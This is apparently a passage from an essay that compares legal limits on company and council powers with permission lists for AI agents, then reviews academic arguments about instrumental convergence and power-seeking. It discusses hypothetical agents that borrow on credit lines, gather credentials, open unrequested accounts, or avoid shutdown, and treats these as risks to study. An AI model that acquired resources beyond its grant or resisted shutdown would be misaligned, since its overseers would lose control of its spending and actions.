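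The second half of this duty matters even when directors have stayed within their listed powers, as in *Eclairs Group v JKX Oil & Gas* (2015). The board of an oil company believed some shareholders were hiding agreements with each other. The company's articles allowed the board to demand information about who controlled the shares, and to restrict the shares if the answers were unsatisfactory. According to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Directors must exercise their powers for proper purposes*, the board used this power to stop those shareholders from voting at the coming annual meeting. The Supreme Court held that the power was for obtaining information and that the directors couldn't use it to influence the vote. As Kingsley Napley's *A director must exercise his/her powers only for a proper purpose* (2015) emphasises, it isn't enough for directors to act honestly to promote the company's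 success.

In this case, the board used a listed power to keep its opponents from voting, which suggests that a list may not stop an agent from gaining influence.

Charities are the main exception to the new regime. They must still restrict their objects, and an outsider who knows it is dealing with a charity gets full protection only if it pays a full price and doesn't know the act is unauthorised. The Act doesn't give a reason, but a plausible one is that donors give money for a particular purpose and, unlike shareholders, can't sell their stake if the managers do something else with the money.

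### The American version

American states also gave up compulsory lists. Delaware's General Corporation Law, which governs many of the largest American companies, requires a certificate of incorporation to state the company's purpose, but "any lawful act or activity" is enough. The Model Business Corporation Act, a template that many other states have adopted, doesn't require a statement of purpose. Section 3.01 gives every corporation the purpose of engaging in "any lawful business" unless its articles set a narrower one. A companion provision, which Getzler quotes, prevents people from challenging a corporation's act on the ground that the corporation lacked the power to do it. As in England, shareholders can still ask a court to stop the act on that ground.

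### Why the doctrine died

The doctrine's most obvious fault was that it put losses on the wrong people. The Supreme Court of Canada later described it as "a protection to no-one and a trap to the unwary". Everyone dealing with a company was presumed to know its memorandum, because it was on a public register. Few suppliers read it, and those who did might still misjudge how a court would interpret "general contractors". Getzler adds that every corporation could have a different set of powers, so a trader who knew one company's limits could not infer another's.

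Companies could also exploit the limits on their powers. Managers could enter a deal outside the company's objects, keep it if it made money, and disown it if it didn't. A company that injured somebody could similarly argue that the harmful activity was beyond its powers and therefore not its own, leaving the victim to sue an employee who might have no money. The US Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1885. In England, the legal scholar John Salmond at first accepted it, but by 1913 he had changed his mind, reasoning that the company was liable for failing to keep its staff within its powers.

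Meanwhile, the protection for investors had largely disappeared, because any competent lawyer could write a charter that let the company do nearly anything. The doctrine mostly affected companies whose lawyers had missed something.

The third problem was lost opportunities. A company that saw a profitable new line of business might have to turn it down, or go ahead and hope that nobody objected. These losses are hard to measure because businesses that never started leave few records. They were probably worst in the first years after *Ashbury*, when companies couldn't change their objects, and became less serious as objects clauses grew wider.

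### Which of these reasons apply to an AI agent

Outsiders were harmed mostly because courts declared contracts void after a supplier had delivered the coal or a bank had lent the money. If software refuses an unlisted action before it happens, there is no contract to undo. For example, if the web shop's agent can't open an account with a second hosting provider, that provider never supplies machines it won't be paid for.

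This only works if software can recognise the forbidden act. Suppose the shop also lets its agent answer customers' emails, and the agent promises someone a refund that the shop never meant to offer. The software would let the email through, because sending email is on the list. The modern rule for companies seems right here, and the shop should honour the promise if the customer relied on it in good faith. Otherwise the shop could keep its agent's good bargains and disown the bad ones, as Victorian managers did.

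Easy evasion is less of a problem if the principal writes the list and the agent can't edit it. The shop's owner wants protection from the agent's mistakes, and so has a reason to keep the list short, which a company's founders usually lacked. But there is still some pressure to lengthen it. An engineer whom the agent wakes three nights in a row will be tempted to add another entry, and one careless entry can have the same effect as the *Bell Houses* clause. "Run any command on the servers", for example, would make most of the other entries redundant. The argument also fails if the agent drafts its own permissions and a busy person approves them without much thought.

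Limiting software to a list of permitted actions loses opportunities just as it did for companies, and blocking may well make the loss worse. An ultra vires contract that suited both sides usually went ahead because neither had reason to challenge it. A blocked action never happens, however useful, so the principal has nothing to ratify afterwards. But the shop's owner can change the list in a few minutes, whereas Ashbury's shareholders could not change theirs. The loss should therefore be greatest when the need is urgent, as on the evening when traffic rose tenfold, or when nobody notices that the software refused something worth doing.

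Blocking also does little about the misuse of listed powers. Company law relies on the duty in section 171 for this, which courts enforce afterwards by examining the directors' reasons. A principal could review an AI agent's reasons in a similar way if it has a reliable record of them. But an AI agent has no money of its own, so it would not be deterred, as directors can be, by the risk of having to pay for a breach personally.

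## Public bodies and the powers implied by a list

English law treats a public body created by statute much as it treated the railway carriage company in *Ashbury*. The body has only the powers that Parliament has given it. But no list can mention every act those powers will require. A council that decides planning applications also has to buy paper, rent offices and answer the telephone. Courts therefore allow some unlisted acts that help with listed ones, but they have had to find a limit so that they don't allow every act that helps.

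### The stag hunt

The Quantock Staghounds regularly hunted red deer over a common owned by Somerset County Council. Tan (1994) reports in *Ethics not a basis for local authority to ban hunting* that the councillors voted 26 to 22 to ban the hunt because they deeply opposed it on ethical grounds. A private landowner could have banned it for any reason.

The council, however, had bought the land under section 120 of the Local Government Act 1972, which lets councils acquire land for "the benefit, improvement or development of their area". Nobody had drawn the councillors' attention to those words. In *R v Somerset County Council, ex parte Fewings*, Mr Justice Laws quashed the ban. He accepted that a ban might be lawful if the council reasonably thought it the best way to manage the herd or protect the area's amenities, but the councillors had based their vote on the morality of hunting. In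 1995 a majority of the Court of Appeal upheld the result on the narrower ground that the councillors had never asked whether a ban would benefit the area.

The case is famous for a rule that Laws stated along the way, which Mortimer (2012) quotes in *Is positive authorisation in law necessary for lawful public body action?* Under this rule, a private person may do anything that the law doesn't prohibit, but any action by a public body "must be justified by positive law". In the notation used earlier, a private person's permitted set is A \ F and a council's is A ∩ L.

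Mortimer regards the rule as settled for bodies that a statute creates, such as councils. It is more controversial for government departments and the police, for whom the permissive view in *Malone* still has supporters. The legal scholar Bruce Harris argues that the government shares an ordinary person's freedom to make contracts or hand out information, as long as it breaks no law and infringes nobody's rights. Public Law for Everyone's *Muddled thinking in the Supreme Court on the "third source"* (2013) defends this view on the ground that the government needs positive authority only for acts that would otherwise be unlawful. Mortimer gives buying paperclips as an example of what this freedom allows. A council lacks this freedom and needs a basis in statute even for that purchase.

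### Means that nobody listed

When a public body does something its list of powers doesn't mention, the legal basis is usually an incidental power. The classic test comes from *Attorney-General v Great Eastern Railway* (1880), in which the House of Lords upheld a railway company's agreement to hire out rolling stock to a neighbouring line. Lord Selborne said that judges should apply the ultra vires doctrine reasonably and permit whatever "may fairly be regarded as incidental to, or consequential upon" the things Parliament had authorised, unless Parliament had expressly prohibited it.

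Lord Blackburn agreed. In *Ashbury* he had thought that a corporation could make any contract Parliament hadn't ruled out. He now accepted that if a statute creates a corporation for a particular purpose, the corporation may not do anything the statute doesn't "expressly or impliedly authorise". As a result, much of the argument was now about what a statute authorises by implication.

For councils, Parliament put the test into section 111 of the 1972 Act, which lets a council do anything that is "calculated to facilitate, or is conducive or incidental to" the discharge of its functions. The courts have read this more narrowly than its literal wording, which covers almost anything useful. They take "functions" to mean the activities that Parliament has entrusted to the council, and they treat section 111 as a subsidiary power that can only support one of those activities.

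Even before section 111, judges had refused to let incidental powers turn into new lines of business. In *Attorney General v Mersey Railway Co* (1907), a railway company ran buses from its station through a town. The buses connected with the trains but also carried ordinary passengers, who could travel any distance they liked. The House of Lords held that the bus business was not incidental to running a railway, even though the buses presumably brought the railway passengers and money.

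### The interest-rate swaps

In the 1980s, the London borough of Hammersmith and Fulham relied on incidental powers to seek profit from interest-rate swaps. By March 1989 it had lawfully borrowed £390 million, mostly for capital projects, and had also entered into many swaps. In a simple swap, two parties choose a notional sum and each pays the other the interest that would be due on it, one at a fixed rate and the other at a variable rate. A council that pays the variable rate gains if interest rates fall and loses if they rise.

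The House of Lords' *Hazell v Hammersmith and Fulham London Borough Council and Others* (1991) records that the council made these swap contracts hoping to profit from its forecasts and use the profits to reduce the burden of interest on its debts. Interest rates rose, the council began to lose heavily, and the district auditor asked the courts to declare the swaps unlawful.

The Court of Appeal thought some of the swaps might be lawful because they were incidental to "debt management", but the House of Lords disagreed. Maitland Chambers' *Hazell v Hammersmith & Fulham LBC (1991)* summarises two of the reasons. Parliament had already regulated councils' borrowing in detail, in a way inconsistent with an implied power to make swaps. And "debt management" described what the council was doing, not a function Parliament had given it. *Hazell v Hammersmith and Fulham London Borough Council* also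 quotes Lord Templeman's point that a power isn't incidental merely because it is "convenient or desirable or profitable".

The swaps were a form of resource acquisition, and money helps with nearly everything a council does. If helping with a function were enough to make an activity incidental to it, any profitable activity would be incidental to all of a council's functions, and the list of functions would no longer exclude much.

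The House of Lords denied councils the power to make swaps of any kind, even though many businesses use them to reduce risk, for example by exchanging an unpredictable rate for a fixed one. The ruling also meant that the banks' swap contracts didn't bind the councils. According to Hansard's *HL Deb 24 January 1991 vol 525 c16WA* (1991), someone who lent money to a council didn't have to check whether it had the power to borrow. The banks had no such protection for swaps, and years of litigation followed over who had to return what.

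### A £25 fee for advice

Later in 1991 the House of Lords decided a much smaller case. Developers often talk to a council's planning officers before applying for planning permission. This helps both sides, since a developer who knows what the council is likely to accept will submit fewer hopeless applications. It also takes up officers' time, especially when several potential bidders for the same plot make enquiries. The London borough of Richmond upon Thames therefore began charging £25 for a consultation. McCarthy & Stone, which wanted to build sheltered housing on the site of a bus garage, paid twice under protest and then sued.

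Everyone agreed that the council could give the advice and that the fee was reasonable. The Court of Appeal held that the council could charge for the service because it didn't have to offer it. The House of Lords reversed that decision, and Estates Gazette's *R v Richmond upon Thames London Borough Council* reprints Lord Lowry's speech explaining why. Deciding planning applications is a function of the council. Giving advice beforehand helps with that function, so section 111 covers it even though it is not a function itself. Charging helps only with the advice, which made it "incidental to the incidental" and outside section 111.

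Lord Lowry also pointed out that charging for a service is always incidental to providing it. So on the council's reading, section 111 would let it charge for everything it did, including what it had a duty to do, and he thought Parliament couldn't have meant that.

### How far a chain of means can go

The rule against the incidental to the incidental is a limit on the length of a chain of means. For any set of acts S, let h(S) be the available acts that help someone carry out an act in S. Starting from the listed acts, we can then define:

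L₀ = A ∩ L

L₁ = L₀ ∪ h(L₀)

L₂ = L₁ ∪ h(L₁)

Deciding planning applications is one of a council's listed functions. Section 111 also lets a council do things that help it carry out those functions, such as giving planning advice, but it goes no further. In Lord Lowry's view, this excludes charging for advice, because charging supports the advice rather than the planning decisions.

Without that stop, each newly permitted act would bring in further acts that help with it. P would grow until it was closed under h, meaning that anything that helps with a permitted act is itself permitted:

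h(P) ⊆ P

At that point the list has become an open-ended grant. It permits roughly what the principal would have permitted by saying "get these things done as well as you can, by any means that help". The original entries now only state the goal. P would nearly always include money, computing power, access and influence, because they help with almost any entry.

A limit on length seems well suited to this problem because the first step away from a listed act is usually specific to that act, such as buying fuel for a delivery. The second and third steps are more likely to involve general-purpose resources, such as a credit line to pay for fuel or a reserve fund in case the credit runs out. But this is only a tendency, and a single step can be very large. An agent that may "process the order backlog" could rent a thousand computers as a direct means of doing so.

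The length of a chain also depends on how somebody describes it. Richmond could have said that the fees helped pay its planning officers and so helped directly with planning decisions. Ordinary tasks, conversely, can be described as long chains. To restart a server, an agent may have to log in, which requires a password, which requires opening a password store. Nobody would refuse to let it open the store because that is three steps removed, since people regard all these steps as parts of restarting a server. Judges can use common sense to decide what counts as one step, but a programmer who wants software to apply the rule has to decide in advance.

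Mortimer finds a similar difficulty in any exception for incidental functions. To decide whether an act is incidental to a power, a court has to ask what the power is for, and it is hard to say which acts are related to that purpose. So applying even a short list to a borderline case requires some understanding of the principal's goals.

### The American bank

The US Supreme Court allowed much more in *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819). Congress had created a national bank, and Maryland had taxed it. The state argued that Congress had no power to create a bank, since founding banks or corporations isn't among its listed powers.

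Chief Justice Marshall replied that the list did include powers to tax, borrow, regulate commerce and wage war. A government that collects revenue in one part of a large country and spends it in another needs to move money, and a bank is a convenient way to do this. The Constitution couldn't list every such means without taking on "the prolixity of a legal code", which the public would never understand. The earlier Articles of Confederation had reserved to the states every power not "expressly" delegated. The Constitution left that word out, and Marshall thought this was probably deliberate.

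The Constitution also allows Congress to make laws that are "necessary and proper" for carrying out its powers. Maryland read "necessary" as "indispensable". Marshall answered that in ordinary use the word often means only convenient or useful. He noted that the clause on state import duties says "absolutely necessary", so the drafters could have used stricter wording here.

Marshall's "convenient" is nearly the standard that Lord Templeman rejected in *Hazell*. The courts may have differed partly because one list is much harder to change than the other. Amending the US Constitution takes a broad national consensus, and Marshall stressed that he was interpreting a constitution, which could only mark "great outlines". Parliament can give councils a new power in any session. A court does less harm by refusing an unlisted power when the list is easy to change. The web shop's list is even easier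 to change than a statute, which is a reason to read it strictly.

Teaching American History's *McCulloch v Maryland* recounts that President Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal of the bank in 1832 because he still considered the bank unconstitutional, despite Marshall's ruling. But by the twentieth century the decision had become widely accepted.

### Powers that need their own entry

Marshall did set a limit, based on the importance of a power. He said that making war, levying taxes and regulating commerce are each "a great substantive and independent power", too important to imply as a means of doing something else. He considered creating a corporation different, because nobody creates one for its own sake. Chief Justice Roberts relied on this limit in the 2012 health insurance case when he refused to treat a requirement to buy insurance as incidental to regulating the insurance market,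 although the court upheld the requirement as a tax.

For an AI agent, the second half of Marshall's reasoning is less reassuring than the first. A power that is only ever a means can serve many different ends, as Bostrom's thesis predicts about resources. So the fact that an agent wants computing power only as a means is a poor reason to treat the power to get more as implied.

English courts are especially strict about public bodies' power to charge money. During the First World War, Parliament gave the Food Controller drastic powers over the food supply, and he used them to charge dairies twopence a gallon for a licence to buy milk in certain areas. The courts held that this was a tax and that he needed clear authority from Parliament to impose it. Lord Lowry applied the same principle to Richmond's £25 charge. A council can charge for a service only if a statute says so expressly or by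 necessary implication. He called this a rigorous test, and showing that a charge would be reasonable isn't enough to meet it. Local Government Lawyer called this an unfortunately narrow view of councils' powers, though a consistent one.

Lord Sumption suggested a broader limit in 2013, in a case about licensing colleges to sponsor foreign students. He found that the Home Secretary's power to run immigration control gave her various incidental administrative powers, including a power to vet sponsors, but that she couldn't use them to coerce anyone or infringe their legal rights without specific authority. Public Law for Everyone calls this muddled, because if the power comes from the statute, then whether it extends to coercion should depend on what the statute means. That seems right as a point about legal sources, but the limit is still a sensible way to read a grant whose author didn't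 consider whether it should allow coercion.

A principal can do the same for an AI agent by requiring some kinds of act to have their own entry in the list, such as spending above a set amount, obtaining credentials and opening accounts. This is easier to apply than a limit on the length of a chain of justification, because no one has to assess the agent's justification or count its steps.

### Implied authority in agency law

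Agency law is more generous than the law on councils. A council's incidental powers depend on its functions, whereas an agent's implied authority, under section 2.02 of the Restatement, depends directly on what the principal wants to achieve. If the agent knows what the principal means by an instruction, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the instruction means what a reasonable person in the agent's position would take it to mean.

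Riedl and Desai give the example of a principal who tells an agent to send a document by overnight mail but doesn't name a carrier, so the agent may choose one. Suppose the principal adds that the document must arrive by 10 a.m. and that the agent may spend up to $100. One carrier charges $95 and the postal service charges $75. An agent who picks the more expensive carrier because the postal service has been unreliable lately is probably acting reasonably and within its authority. If the agent spends $150 and this exceeds its authority, it has to pay the extra $50 itself.

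The example contains both forms of grant. The agent uses its judgment about what serves the goal, but it has no authority to exceed the $100 limit, even for a good reason.

Carrying out a listed act can also mean carrying out an unlisted one. Open Casebook describes a photographer whose business manager may endorse and deposit cheques from publishers but understands that she may not make any other agreements that bind the photographer. A line on the back of one cheque states that whoever endorses it gives up all claims against the publisher. Her signature would both endorse the cheque, which is on her list, and give up claims, which is not. An AI agent that has to accept a supplier's terms before it can use a permitted service is in much the same position.

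Agency law can interpret an agent's authority broadly partly because a human agent owes the principal loyalty and, unlike software, may be liable for exceeding it.

### The agent that wants more servers

In the earlier example of the web shop's busy evening, the agent may add up to two servers, but the shop needs eight. If the shop's hosting account has also reached its spending limit, the agent can't add even those two. The provider would raise the limit if the shop paid a deposit, which the agent could get by drawing on a credit line in the shop's name.

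Under the *Great Eastern* test, asking the provider for a higher limit is fairly incidental to adding the two servers. Drawing on the credit line might be too, if a judge read the test generously. *McCarthy & Stone* would rule out using the credit line, because the credit helps pay the deposit, the deposit helps obtain the higher limit, and only the higher limit directly helps with a listed act.

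Under *Hazell*, the first question is whether the company has already dealt with the subject. If the company set the spending limit to control costs, the agent has no implied power to raise it, however convenient that would be. If the limit is just the provider's default setting, the objection to implying that power is much weaker.

*McCulloch* would be the most permissive. A higher limit and a loan are useful means of carrying out a listed power, and an account with a second provider might be too. The agent would have to stop only if borrowing money in the company's name counted as a great and independent power, as it probably should. Under agency law, the agent's authority would depend on what the company would reasonably expect, and a reasonable agent that is already allowed to page an engineer would page one before taking out a loan.

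None of these tests allows the agent to add a third server. "Up to two" is an express limit, like the $100 for postage, and incidental powers only fill gaps. If the entry had said "add servers as needed", it would have covered all eight servers without any of these tests. The doctrines matter when the list doesn't address something, so a principal who cares about a particular resource does better to set a numerical limit on it than to rely on implied powers.

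### The Localism Act and the property boom

English councils later moved from a list of powers to an almost open-ended grant, which provides a rough test of whether lists restrain the pursuit of resources. In 2009 the Court of Appeal held that a group of London councils had no power to join a mutual insurer, even though they expected it to save money. The decision helped to persuade ministers that councils needed a broader power. Section 1 of the Localism Act 2011, in force from early 2012, gave each council "power to do anything that individuals generally may do".

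This reversed the rule in *Fewings* for most purposes. The new power is even wider than an open-ended grant, because what a council does with it doesn't have to benefit the council or its area. But existing statutory restrictions still apply where the new power overlaps with an old one, and a council using the new power for a commercial purpose has to do so through a company. The Act also left the older listed powers in force.

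Some councils then borrowed heavily to invest. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, estimated in *Local authority investment in commercial property* (2020) that English councils spent £6.6 billion on commercial property in the three years to March 2019. That was more than fourteen times the total for the previous three years. A small minority of councils did most of the buying, largely with borrowed money. Spelthorne, a district in Surrey with about 100,000 residents, borrowed around £1 billion and bought a BP office campus, among other properties. Thurrock, in Essex, put hundreds of millions of pounds into companies that owned solar farms. It lost so much that in 2022 it declared it could not balance its budget.

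The general power probably explains rather little of why councils sought money on an unprecedented scale after they received it, although the timing looks at first like good evidence for listing powers instead.

Councils already had the powers they needed. The Local Government Act 2003 lets them borrow and invest for any purpose relevant to their functions, or for "the prudent management" of their financial affairs. With the second purpose, Parliament added to the list something quite similar to debt management, which the House of Lords had refused to recognise as a function in *Hazell* twelve years earlier. Councils could also buy land under section 120 of the 1972 Act, the section at issue in *Fewings*. A council that wanted to own an office block directly had good reason to use these older powers, because the general power would have required it to set up a company.

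The 2011 Act may still have contributed indirectly. If a council's functions now include whatever the general power covers, "any purpose relevant to its functions" becomes a much wider basis for borrowing. The Act also made it easier to set up companies, and councils lent large sums to companies they owned, though some councils had been doing so for years before 2011.

Budget cuts gave councils a motive to invest. The National Audit Office calculated in 2018 that government funding for English councils had fallen by 49% in real terms since 2010–11, and rent from an office block could replace some of the lost grant. But nearly every council faced cuts and only a minority invested on this scale, so the cuts can't be the whole explanation either.

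Cheap loans fit the timing of the boom better than the general power does. The power had existed for about four years when the boom began, and interest rates were by then extremely low. Councils could borrow from the Public Works Loan Board, a government lender, at rates little above the government's own, and the board didn't ask what the money was for. Official guidance said councils should not borrow purely to invest for profit, but they only had to take the guidance into account, and some did so anyway.

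In 2020 the Treasury stopped the board from lending to any council that planned to buy property mainly for the income. Such purchases declined, although the pandemic had also made shops and offices much less attractive by then. Councils kept their general power throughout, but the Treasury had restricted their access to cheap loans, which is a limit on A rather than on L.

The swaps of the 1980s also suggest that listing powers does not reliably prevent this behaviour. Hammersmith and Fulham had only listed powers but still made speculative contracts for years before a court stopped it. The motive was similar too. In the House of Lords' *Westdeutsche Landesbank Girozentrale v. Islington London Borough Council* (1996), the judges observed that swaps with an upfront payment particularly attracted councils whose local taxes the government had capped, because the payment escaped the usual controls.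 The list did greatly affect who bore the losses. The swaps were void, so much of the cost fell on the banks, whereas Thurrock's loans were valid and its residents had to help repay them through higher taxes and reduced services.

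## Why a broad goal is said to favour acquiring resources

The councils that bought office blocks and solar farms wanted money mainly to pay for other things, and money would have been useful whatever their priorities were. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) similarly argues that advanced AI systems with quite different goals would share certain "drives", including one towards acquiring resources. Bostrom credited Omohundro with the underlying idea and developed it into the instrumental convergence thesis.

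Omohundro's later paper *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that needs computing power to run its algorithms and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors. The seemingly harmless goal of playing chess therefore gives it a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It also has a reason to act early, because it can then use the resources for longer and stop others from getting them first.

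The robot can do this without feeling any urge to. Bostrom points out that people have no "drive" to fill out their tax returns, but most do it because it averts trouble that would interfere with their other aims.

### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. The agent ranks outcomes by how well they serve its goal, and tries to get the best one it can.
2. More resources bring more outcomes within its reach.
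3. For most goals, some of the added outcomes are better than anything the agent could reach before.
4. The agent sees this and can act on it.
5. Nothing in its goal or situation outweighs the gain.

If all five hold, agents with most goals will try to acquire resources.

The mathematical core is very simple. Let S be the set of outcomes the agent can reach now, and T the set it could reach with more money or computing power. Let v(o) be how highly its goal ranks an outcome o. If T contains everything in S, then

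max v(o) over T ≥ max v(o) over S

because adding members to a set can't make its best member worse. But this only shows that the agent would do at least as well with more resources. The argument needs it to do better, and for most goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave "most" a precise meaning.

### One outcome or a choice of three

Suppose an agent can go left or right. Going left leads to a single final outcome, w. Going right leads to a further choice between three final outcomes, x, y and z. To represent complete ignorance about the agent's goal, draw the values of the four outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and each outcome is equally likely to be the best. Going right is the better action whenever the best outcome is x, y or z, so

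P(right is best) = 3/4

With n outcomes on the right instead of three, the probability is n/(n + 1), which is about 91% for ten outcomes.

If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the outcome on the left averages 1/2, and the best of the three on the right averages 3/4. Turner and colleagues use "power" to mean roughly this average, which is how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over the goals it might have.

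The theorem starts from any assignment of values to outcomes, whether or not the values are independent, and considers every way of reshuffling them. Suppose w is worth 10 and the others 3, 2 and 1, so the agent should go left. There are 24 ways to arrange these four values, and w gets the 10 in only six. In the other 18, the agent should go right. The theorem's "most" means that at least as many reshufflings favour the action with more options as favour the alternative.

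Turner and colleagues apply this to shutdown. A switched-off agent stays in one state forever, whereas a running agent can still reach many. So for most goals, in this sense, the best policy avoids shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, most ways of scoring the game's states make it best not to run straight into a ghost, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring.

### What the theorem assumes

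The theorem concerns Markov decision processes. These are models with a finite number of states, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each next state. Each state has a reward, and the agent's goal is to maximise the sum or average of these rewards over time. The agent is optimal, meaning that it always finds the best policy for its goal.

Real agents mostly don't satisfy these assumptions. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that in many real tasks the agent can't observe the whole situation, and that training rarely produces optimal policies. They expected the main conclusions to still apply, and a chapter of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies.

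The environment must also be structured so that the options on one side include a copy of the options on the other, and the agent has to care about the future. In the paper's main example, if rewards are independent and identically distributed, an agent that cares only about its next reward is equally likely to go either way, because the extra options come later.

The theorem is about keeping options open, not money or computing power. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they say they haven't proved that superintelligent AI would seek power.

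### Whether the agent ranks outcomes and sees the advantage

Tarsney (2025) partly defends the argument in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, but makes what he calls a substantive assumption that agents maximise expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Gallow, one of the argument's main critics, wonders in *Instrumental Divergence* why software that plays chess or manages someone's finances must have desires at all, but grants that it does in order to examine the rest of the argument.

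The assumption seems a reasonable approximation for the web shop's agent, since the company has given it a goal and it chooses steps that serve that goal. But the stated goal may not be the only thing that affects its choices. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model said no, because the point was to save lives and reduce suffering. This is some evidence that language models don't interpret goals as literally as the chess robot does, although a model's answer to a hypothetical question may not match what it does with real tools.

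An agent also has to recognise that resources would help. Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to be better at this, which suggests that the argument gets stronger as AI improves. Less capable agents may have good reason to choose fewer options. Turner and colleagues describe a choice between two doors. Behind the first, the agent can easily reach either of two outcomes. Behind the second there are three outcomes, but nearly all of an astronomical number of actions lead to the same one. An agent that can't find the rare exceptions has more real choice behind the first door. Turner and colleagues compare this to a lottery, where it would be odd to say people have the power to win just because they could pick the winning ticket.

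### Whether more resources widen the choice

Tarsney describes an agent's position by how probable it can make various outcomes. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with an unknown goal is more likely to choose the first. If the first expands the agent's options in every direction, any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will choose it, and would even take a small risk to reach it. Money, energy and computing power seem to expand an agent's options like this, although Tarsney admits that treating them this way "involves quite a bit of idealization".

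Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. If the shop's agent spends an hour opening an account with a second hosting provider, it can't spend that hour fixing a slow database. It may then be impossible to say which option gives the agent more power without knowing its goal.

Tarsney proves this with an example that works for any number of outcomes above two. With ten outcomes, one position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other position lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving the other nine at 1/12 each. The table shows the expected value of each position for two goals.

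| The agent's goal | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 11/12 |
| One outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 1/9 | 1/4 |

An easily pleased agent wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while a hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Tarsney concludes that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose.

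The prediction is firmer for an agent that has a good chance of gaining absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever the agent's goal, no position is better than this, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. But if future agents have many rivals, and seeking power is risky and means giving up other good things, the thesis may predict rather little.

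If the goal of the web shop's agent concerns only the shop's servers, an administrator's login might give the agent near-absolute power over everything the goal covers. The incentive to seek power could therefore arise on a much smaller scale than the global one Tarsney has in mind.

### Whether "most goals" describes any particular agent

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia with randomly drawn desires. The values she places on possible outcomes are drawn independently, from distributions that are symmetric around the same average. Under these assumptions, Sia is as likely to prefer one act to another as the reverse, so in a single choice between acquiring resources and doing something else, she has only a 50% chance of preferring the resources.

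Gallow does find three biases when Sia has more acts to choose from or makes several choices in a row. She leans towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. He argues that none of these amounts to a general bias towards resources.

The bias towards later choices agrees with the left-and-right example. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and the game ends when she takes one. She will probably wait on the first day, because the best prize probably comes later. But preferring more choices can also lead her to give up safety. Suppose she can take a safe exit that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette, and she gets the same choice again each time she survives. With random desires, she is likely to play at least one round, because she gets more choices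 if she survives and none if she exits.

Random desires are a strange model of real goals, however. Under a goal of keeping the shop running, two worlds that differ only in the colour of the office carpet would have nearly the same value, whereas under Gallow's assumptions their values are unrelated. Sia may also like or dislike acquiring resources for its own sake. People who give goals to AI agents mostly care about results, so the usefulness of resources should matter more for those agents than for Sia.

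In a discussion of his draft of *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow replied that anyone who rejects his way of drawing desires should say which distribution to use instead. Tarsney partly answers this. His results assume only that every reshuffling of the values is equally likely, no goal is ruled out in advance, and the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes, so the values don't have to be independent. He also suggests that an agent we know nothing about is no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it, so some tendency towards power may well remain even if agents have such feelings.

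Thorstad objects to reshuffling goals at all. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers gives the values of a robber. With blackmail and murder added to the options, most reshufflings favour a crime, but this doesn't make Thorstad any more likely to commit one. His values came from his upbringing and moral learning, not from shuffling, and AI training doesn't shuffle values either.

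He makes a related point with Dreamland, an imaginary network of states where an agent can count sheep in many ways but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there, so designers could make agents safe just by telling them about it. More plausibly, a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same. But then the number of states an agent can reach doesn't tell us much about whether it will resist shutdown either.

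Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good goals, but say it may be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. This doesn't fully answer Thorstad, who seems right that counting outcomes matters only if the agent's goal distinguishes between them. But money usually affects outcomes that people's goals do distinguish, such as whether a shop's pages load. The case for expecting an agent to seek money is therefore stronger when based on what its particular goal requires than on a count of all possible goals.

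### Whether anything outweighs the gain

Gallow also points out that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing, though his main case doesn't depend on this. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't trying to become one, because he would rather have the time. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible shouldn't stop to hoard resources, since this would delay the milk.

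Turner and colleagues give a mathematical example of the same problem. One path leads to three final outcomes, and a shorter path leads to two of them. The longer path gives more power (3/4 compared with 2/3, if the outcomes' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1), but it is the best choice only one time in three, when the shorter path can't reach the most valuable outcome.

Some people reply that acquiring resources would have very little downside for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about its desires. He is right that a small downside doesn't follow from intelligence alone, but the reply is more convincing for ordinary business agents. The web shop's agent can rent a server in a few seconds, and the company pays the bill. Unless the agent's goal covers spending, the price won't discourage it. By contrast,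 LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI that would limit its own growth because its goal is to use as few resources as possible.

Competing values can also outweigh the gain from acquiring resources. Thorstad says he has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He distinguishes three claims: that resources would help agents achieve their goals, that agents are likely to pursue them, and that agents would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He argues that the usual arguments for existential risk depend on the third claim, and that the theorems don't establish it.

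Tarsney doesn't try to defend that whole argument either, but he notes that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be "more than enough to worry about".

A company choosing how to instruct its agent has the more modest worry that the agent will run up bills, collect passwords or open accounts that nobody asked for. Thorstad's arguments are less reassuring about this, since he agrees that most people sometimes pursue money. An agent unwilling to do anything as drastic as robbing a bank could still cause a company a good deal of trouble.

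### Goals that the agent can finish

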